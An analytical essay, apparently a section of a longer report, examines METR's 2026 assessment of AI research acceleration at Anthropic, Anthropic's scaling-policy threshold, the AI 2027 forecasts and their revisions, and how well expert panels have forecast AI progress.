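METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a much deeper investigation. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw:

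- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms and training had become
- figures for training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents
- surveys of how much each team thought AI was helping
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- Anthropic's forecasts for a future model

METR also interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times, on a broad list of topics that left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide information. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the best informed in the company on measuring acceleration, met METR's team often and did some of the analysis. This surely helped METR understand the data, but it also means METR did not work entirely independently of the people it was studying.

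METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The study therefore can't show whether safety research is getting its fair share of resources.

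Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR says a substantial acceleration would have been surprising in advance. Ideas get harder to find, and much of AI progress comes from growing computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the overall pace. Some outsiders had also expected little acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The investigation could therefore have produced evidence against forecasts of an intelligence explosion, as a test of them should be able to do.

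### How much faster the models were improving

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the index before and after October 2025, and also tried other methods of analysis. The last column below converts each factor into how long Anthropic would now need to make progress that used to take two years.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Time for two years of earlier progress |
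|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 13 months |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 8 to 22 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | 12 months |

The 95% interval allows for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method. Some reasonable methods give figures well below 1.5, and the lowest is close to no acceleration. Most of the METR staff on the project shared the overall judgement, though staff still disagreed among themselves after seeing the private evidence.

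METR's figure of 1.9 depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and The Indian Express gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document describing that model's abilities and risks. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace before or after it. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

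Forecasters had already discussed the jump in the spring. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that it could be a fluke, since one data point hardly changes a trend. Anthropic's models had also been behind on the ECI, so the company might just have caught up. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to Epoch AI's, which would inflate its internal scores.

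Three further models on the steeper line make a fluke much less likely, but they don't rule out the catching-up explanation, which concerns the earlier rate. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look like a bigger acceleration. The drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers also supports this explanation. METR says the drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. OpenAI's models have been improving only slightly faster than the frontier trend, which is another reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

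The AECI also covers mostly tasks that a computer can check. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is unsure how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work, where OpenAI's records show slower gains in reliability. However, the index could also understate progress, because Anthropic's models now solve most of the tasks in some benchmarks, which leaves less room for their scores to rise. METR saw evidence that AECI growth had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had recently risen further.

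Taken together, the public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but it is much less convincing about the exact figure.

### Why METR attributes most of it to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses far more computing power than it used to, but its computing power was already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier rate of improvement. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster than before. METR had Anthropic's figures and found no increase in the growth rate that could explain the acceleration.

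This is an advance on what outsiders could establish. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which had led Todd to suggest that Anthropic might have increased training compute unusually sharply, bringing forward gains that it couldn't repeat. Forecasting AI Futures had the same suspicion but couldn't find reliable estimates of the compute used. METR could check Anthropic's own figures, though it couldn't publish them.

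It is much less certain that AI caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but calls this substantially uncertain. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the public part of METR's reasoning. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted.

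The argument works well against a single event, such as a breakthrough, which would usually lift scores for a while before they returned to the old rate of growth. It is weaker against a cause that keeps operating, such as a training method that the company keeps extending to new kinds of tasks. METR may have good evidence against such a cause, but if so, Anthropic removed it.

The published figures also can't rule out that the original causes, other than AI, are still at work. METR thinks that these causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI later became the main cause. If the pace has been roughly constant since October 2025, this account requires the other causes to have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could have happened, and a single line fitted to a year of noisy scores could easily hide a slow patch in the middle.

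Measuring AI's contribution directly would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have improved its models without AI, and the company has no comparable team working without it. METR instead combined the benchmark trend with interviews, surveys and internal records. The twelvefold figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service. The average answer had doubled in the few months since staff were asked about Claude Mythos 5, though nobody thinks the company's progress also doubled.

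Anthropic's staff also told METR in interviews that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, which suggests that people still direct the research. They said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So if METR is right, Anthropic's pace has doubled well before AI could replace its researchers. In May, METR had accused the company of overlooking this possibility.

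### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

A twelvefold gain for researchers looks inconsistent with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures fit together. Although she works at METR, she didn't take part in the study or see the full version. Her argument has four steps:

1. AI capabilities depend on both software and training compute. Only software progress has sped up, so it must have more than doubled to double the total. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
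2. Software progress itself depends on both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep going at the new pace, the uplift has to grow.
4. After several months of this, the uplift needed today may be around 10 times.

The first step can be reconstructed with simple arithmetic. If software and computing each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing grows as before, software progress must triple for total progress to double. If software supplied two-thirds, software progress must rise to 2.5 times its earlier rate.

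Cotra finds that her result fits the staff polls surprisingly well. But the calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. If computing has two-thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill guessed for OpenAI, the second step uses a cube instead of a square, and the range becomes 8 to 27. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the first two steps give an uplift of only about 3. That would match the threefold speed-up in METR's wider survey equally well, so agreement between a rough model and a casual poll is weak evidence.

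Her argument is still useful because it shows how both figures could be right and why she considers a doubling so significant. She says Anthropic probably couldn't have got the same effect no matter how many people it hired, since ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one.

She then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, and concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This conclusion depends on both the feedback claim and the automation claim. METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant ones. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in its assessment.

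That finding is relevant to the dispute over computing power. In the less optimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more experiments at close to full scale. If Anthropic doubled its pace while its computing power for both experiments and training grew no faster than before, that version is probably wrong. However, METR's public claim about the causes covers only training compute, and Anthropic removed the details on bottlenecks.

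The lack of a visible bottleneck also isn't evidence that r is above 1. A company could double its pace by using AI for many tasks, then find that the next gains come more slowly. To support the feedback claim, the acceleration factor would have to keep rising because each generation of models helped more than the last. One year at about twice the old pace is too short to show this.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

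The estimate matters to Anthropic because of a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of the policy treats the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when this is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing or other inputs. Rodriguez reports that by the time the threshold is met, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

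Anthropic and METR made a series of statements about it within three months:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2, and probably too high, but exceeding 2 is plausible |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
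| Early November | Anthropic's stock-market filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's study | About twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI |

Brinsa (2026) gives the private wording in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic did warn publicly that it had become less confident because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

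The difference between 1.97 and 2 is statistically meaningless when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. But only readers of the public version would have thought the company was safely below its threshold. A company that sets itself a numerical threshold has a reason to describe an estimate near it in whichever way avoids the consequences of crossing it, even if nobody intends to mislead.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. From her reading of the study and the policy, Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by November.

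Her reading is reasonable but not the only one. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that was a slow period for Anthropic, the factor under the policy is below 1.9. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks.

The comparison also depends on how much of the speedup is due to AI. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. Anthropic could then truthfully deny in September that AI had produced a sustained doubling, even if METR truthfully reported a doubled pace mostly due to AI. As Cotra describes it, the policy's test is whether overall progress has doubled and whether AI is a plausible explanation, not whether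 AI caused a doubling by itself.

The first condition also covers a doubling that Anthropic merely expects, so a company that tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold has come very close to meeting it. The published evidence makes it about as likely as not that Anthropic had met the threshold. Since METR calls this an early-warning threshold, it would be sensible for the company to act as though it had been met, without waiting for a precise estimate.

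Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said on 5 November that the company would share its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy, along with new safety and security measures. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

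### A test that outsiders cannot repeat

The study tested its researchers' own expectations. They began with a view about what they would probably find, looked at data that could have contradicted it, and most of them changed their minds. Other people have to treat the study more like expert testimony, and METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal for a question this important.

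There are some reasons to trust the study. METR's conclusion contradicted what Anthropic had told the public in August, and METR disclosed the redactions and its own conflict of interest. Anthropic removed evidence but left METR free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. The study would be worth very little if Anthropic had censored those conclusions.

But METR depends on AI companies for access, and noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this dependence troubled some critics even before the study. Anthropic has since said that six METR staff will get "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but who gets in still depends on company policy. Bank examiners work under far stricter standards of independence than METR does.

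It is unclear which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome news that its AI speeds up its own research. But the same news brings extra safeguards and political scrutiny, and it fits badly with chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. These motives don't cancel out, but they make it less likely that the result is simply what the company wanted.

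McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, and it creates a lasting problem for anyone who wants to test these forecasts. The best evidence that AI is accelerating research will often describe how to accelerate it, so companies will have more reason to hide the evidence as it gets stronger.

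Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, though he wanted fewer of them. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could have experts examine it privately, or a second evaluator chosen by someone other than Anthropic could do so. Either review would test METR's judgement without giving competitors the roadmap.

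Outsiders can also test part of the result once Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4 or their successors, by scoring them on benchmarks that Anthropic doesn't control. If the acceleration is real and lasts, models released in the following year should again improve about as much as models previously did in two years. If progress falls back to the old rate, the acceleration was temporary or the internal scores were inflated. The scores wouldn't show how much AI had contributed, since they would look the same whatever the cause.

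People reacted without waiting for any of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his expected date for an intelligence explosion earlier and called himself "scared, sad, and angry". One sceptic of such scenarios wrote that the study "is missing too much". Mother Jones noted that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI thought those risks were a few years away, not months.

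Cotra, who was among the most alarmed, agreed with the sceptic that concrete evidence was lacking. She said the debate most urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality" of it. She called the study the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, but much of her alarm depends on METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI, which are among the things Anthropic removed.

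## AI 2027 and expert panels scored against events

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast dates for an intelligence explosion, which they have updated publicly ever since, so he had more to revise than most people when METR published its study. Few other forecasters of an explosion have left a record that anyone can score. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts about AI, also has such a record, with much later dates.

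### How AI 2027 reached its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about the few years after its publication, with two alternative endings. In the story, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

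*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) provided the supporting models, which forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. A company with this kind of AI could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents would not have to be good at deciding which experiments to run.

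One of the models extended METR's time horizons:

1. It started from 15 minutes, METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time. Lifland chose 10 years, because he thought METR's tasks were much easier than real work of the same length.
3. The horizon doubled in 4.5 months at first. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Otherwise, the doubling time would probably stay the same.
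4. They added about four months for the agents to become cheap and fast enough, and took off about one because companies have better models than the public can use.

The other model accounted for the gaps between benchmarks and real work. The forecasters extrapolated past scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and projected that AI would beat about 95% of human attempts in 2026. They then estimated how many more months of progress, at the 2024 rate, it would take to reach a superhuman coder. They considered seven gaps, including large codebases, work without ready-made tests, and anything they had failed to think of.

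Lifland's central estimates for the seven gaps add up to about 43 months, Jurkovic's to about 33, and those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to about 75. FutureSearch allowed 18 months for agents to learn to work without tests and detailed instructions, while Lifland allowed six. None of them had much data on that gap or on most of the others.

Both models then shortened the estimated time, on the assumption that AI would speed up research along the way. For example, if AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed, the multiplier at the halfway point should have been about 1.9, but a bug in the code made it about 3.1. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and said it had brought the model's median forward by about nine months.

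The forecasters' median dates were later than the scenario's. After allowing for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a later note that 2027 had been their most likely year. A median can fall well after the most likely year because a technology can arrive decades later than expected, but only a little earlier. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch called 2027 conceivable but gave a median more than eight years away.

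So it would be wrong to score AI 2027 as a claim that an explosion would probably happen in 2027. But readers had some reason to read it that way, because its authors named it after that year and added the explanatory note only in November 2025.

### A curve that sets its own deadline

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its most important objection concerns the faster-than-exponential curve in the time-horizon model. If the first doubling takes T months and each doubling is shorter than the last by a fraction a, then

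time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds T/a. With T at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows what this does to the two forecasters' thresholds, counting from March 2025 and leaving out the later adjustments:

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
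| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| A trillion years | 2045 or later | December 2028 at the latest |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds more than two years to the wait if the doubling time is constant, but only about eight months if it shrinks. The starting horizon also hardly matters when doubling times shrink. titotal reports that someone reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035 because the simulation also included runs with constant or lengthening doubling times.

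The result therefore depends heavily on *a*, which Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed at a single value. If *a* were 5%, the deadline would be seven and a half years away instead of under four, and if it were 2%, almost nineteen.

Their main argument for a shrinking doubling time was that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Moving from week-long tasks to year-long ones may therefore take fewer new skills than moving from hour-long tasks to week-long ones. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can often get through a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job takes experience, and AI has fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Another of their arguments, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, turned out to support slower growth, if anything, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

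It is plausible that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AI system that could do everything a person can do would have no obvious upper limit on task length. But this doesn't support 10% over any other figure, and the forecast date depends on which figure is used.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared and accepted some of its points. He had already begun revising the model in response to feedback, and the new version allowed for uncertainty about *a*. His median moved from 2027 to 2029 in the time-horizon model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. He and his colleagues still thought it worthwhile to publish the least bad model they could build, so that others could see where the dates came from and improve on them. *The practical value of flawed models* also defends this kind of modelling, though its author had distrusted the curve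 enough to set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

titotal could find these faults only because the forecasters had published their code, which is good evidence for the benefits of openness. The forecasters' defence is less convincing about the impression their models gave. Simulations with thousands of runs look more rigorous than the guesses that go into them, and the forecast's page did not warn readers that it relied on intuitive judgement until December 2025.

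Events have not yet shown whether the doubling time of AI time horizons is constant or shrinking. In the ten months after March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months would have produced 4.7-fold growth, and a shrinking one 5.2-fold growth. METR's error margins are far wider than that difference. By December 2026, the horizon at 80% success should reach about 6 hours if the doubling time is constant and about 16 hours if it is shrinking. That would be a clearer test if METR's tasks could measure horizons that long precisely.

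### Six revisions in nineteen months

The forecasters later changed the milestone they were predicting. An automated coder is an AI system that a company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers.

| Date | Milestone | New forecast | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's two models: 2029 and 2030, each about two years later | Feedback on the original models |
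| December 2025 | Automated coder | Three to five years later than in the old model | Less help expected from AI before it fully automates coding |
| February 2026 | Scenario's path from automated coding to superintelligence | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | Measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028, from late 2029. Lifland moved by a similar amount | Evidence since the December model |
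| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027. Halstead: January 2029. Lifland: January 2030 | New methods, and progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, according to all the authors | METR's study of Anthropic, more than any other source |

The December row received the most press coverage. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributed a significant part of the delay to lower expectations of how much AI would help with research before full automation. 一色's Japanese commentary, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gave the model's central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, but attributed the delay to electricity shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply. Kokotajlo's expectation had moved much less than the model's. According to The Independent's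 *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, he said that his timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030.

In November 2025, Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was not coming in 2027 and that the scenario had always been fiction. The forecast gave 2027 only as the most likely year, so a later median does not refute it. Marcus was right, though, that influential people had read the scenario as a prediction. His claim that AGI would not arrive in 2027 will be easy to score at the end of that year if people can agree on what counts as AGI.

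In their February grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the change in each measure with the change they had predicted. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve Lifland and Kokotajlo originally published, which contained an error.

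The overall figure of 65% also depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The authors preferred the method that gave the lowest figure and published the grades in a spreadsheet, which makes it harder to accuse them of grading their own work generously. In July, later data raised their estimate to about 75%. Getting the direction right and overstating the speed by a third is good by the standards of this subject, but any forecast of steady progress would have predicted increases in many of these measures.

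By August, the authors had found another way to predict an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumed that the gain from AI in coding speed grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's central estimates, the calculation is short:

1. AI makes engineers twice as fast today, a gain of 1.
2. An automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times, a gain of 19.
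3. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings.
4. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives May 2028.

This method does not require a guess about what time horizon an automated coder needs. If the true speed-up today were only 1.2 times, near the top of what METR measured in its repeat of the developer trial, the date would be only a year later. But if the gain took ten months to double instead of five, the date would be early 2030. The five-month estimate relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, which have all the problems described earlier. The authors argue that the trend can still be right if staff exaggerate by a constant amount.

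### Whether the November update went too far

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's study. They inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had also given an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In the update, he and all his co-authors thought it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

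A surprise that big should change a forecast, but it is less clear by how much, because the model that made the event look improbable may be wrong. The authors kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, and the median of those runs was February 2027. But the model had put the probability of that acceleration below 4%, so the few runs that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

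They also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which do not allow for further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
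| Staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of these methods use recent figures from Anthropic, so an unusual year at one company would affect them together. The 1.7 in METR's study is also tentative. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's plausible range for the overall pace, 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to an AI contribution of about 1.2 to 2.1 times, and the low end of that range would have surprised hardly anyone.

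Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% chance to a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027. For METR's result to raise that to 60%, the result would have to be six times as likely if such a system arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. A ratio of six seems reasonable if the acceleration is really 1.7 times and still rising, but the ratio would be much smaller if the figure could easily be 1.2 or 1.3.

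The project's dates first moved later and then, from April 2026, moved earlier three times in a row. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because any change they expect should already be in the forecast. The run of earlier dates therefore suggests, if anything, that the forecasters had been reacting too slowly rather than overreacting to news, although three revisions is a small number.

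Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the people who changed their minds in November should have believed what the companies were already saying about their internal pace. He also worries that some have now overcorrected. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

Other evidence gives some support for his caution. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 projected. But Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace is five months ahead of the scenario, though in February they had graded the same kind of contribution as behind schedule. The contribution may have grown very quickly during 2026, or estimates of it may be too noisy to support a date.

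The direction of the November update therefore seems justified, but its size is hard for outsiders to defend because Anthropic removed much of the evidence for it. Showing that 2027 is a serious possibility requires much less of that evidence than showing that it is likely.

### What the expert panels expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both experts and superforecasters to reduce the influence of any single group of enthusiasts or sceptics. Superforecasters have excellent records on earlier forecasting questions but usually no special knowledge of AI. In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts individually, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other.

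Some of the questions now have answers, and both groups had expected slower progress in AI. In July 2025, for example, an AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better:

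| Forecast | Score, since it happened | Score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Experts, 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.007 |
| A coin toss, 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups did much worse here than a coin toss would have. One bad score proves little, because a good forecaster who gives many events a 2% chance should see a few of them happen. The panels also underestimated several other measures of AI progress, which is more worrying. But these misses are not independent, since anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong about most benchmarks.

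The institute's newer panel surveys several hundred experts repeatedly, which can show whether they learn from their mistakes. These experts also underestimated progress on the hard programming problems discussed earlier. The institute has said that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. A system counts as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80%. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore not reach an even chance of AGI until after 2050.

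These forecasts and those of the AI Futures Project differ by about two decades, and their different definitions can't explain the whole gap. AI that automates all white-collar work would come close to meeting the panel's definition, and Kokotajlo's group gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study, so its next survey should show whether experts found the study as important as Kokotajlo did. The experts' record of underestimating AI is a reason to expect AGI sooner than they do, but it doesn't support any particular earlier date. A panel can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that whole occupations are much harder to automate.

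The institute and METR have also run a pilot study in which they asked forecasters directly about an acceleration of AI research. Such an acceleration is much closer to an intelligence explosion than a mathematics contest is, but much harder to score. METR's estimate could not have clearly resolved a question about whether progress would be twice as fast by the end of 2026, because the estimate's plausible range extends well below and above two.

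### Whether short-run accuracy says anything about an explosion

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory, or on personal judgement. There are no past events similar to extinction by AI and no well-tested theory of it, so forecasters can use only their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a good record on ordinary questions is no evidence of good judgement about an unprecedented one.

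Scoring can't easily detect large relative errors in very small probabilities. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster says p, their Brier score will be worse on average by (p − q)² than if they had said q. Someone who says 1% when the truth is 1 in 10,000 therefore loses only about 0.0001 per question. The estimate is a hundred times too high, yet no realistic number of questions would reveal the error. The difference would matter greatly to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

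AI forecasters provide some evidence that accuracy on one kind of question does not automatically carry over to another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash, they did significantly worse. The systems may have misunderstood the questions, and later ones may do better. Still, a conditional question about next year is much closer to ordinary forecasting than a question about an intelligence explosion is.

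Forecasters can reply that an explosion, unlike extinction, should have observable stages, so people can score forecasts of them. Progress can't become ten times faster without first becoming two and then five times faster, and AI would have to do more and more of the research along the way. Kokotajlo's model, for instance, gave a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, the model's Brier score on that question is at least 0.92, and its authors are now looking for the fault. A bare probability of extinction can't be tested in any similar way, as a hypothesis ought to be.

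The reply has a limit, because someone who scores a forecast's assumptions and finds them good can still trust its date too much. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power available for training AI with several guesses at how much AGI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of her contested assumptions held up, including the one that more computing power would keep producing better AI. But her headline date, in the 2050s, looks about twenty years too late. When Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to the calculation in 2023, the median moved only from 2053 to 2043.

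Good scores on early milestones support only the parts of a forecast that those milestones test. Rising benchmark scores are weak evidence about whether the returns to research effort will stay above 1 once AI does all the research, because nobody has yet observed research under those conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is still strong against a precise probability of what happens after an explosion, but weaker against a forecast that progress will be three times as fast by a given date. Such a speed-up is unprecedented but close to things people have measured.

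Forecasters also have to state probabilities as numbers. In November 2026, according to Mother Jones, Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, spoke of a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. If no such disaster happens by the end of May 2027, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was, because a "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

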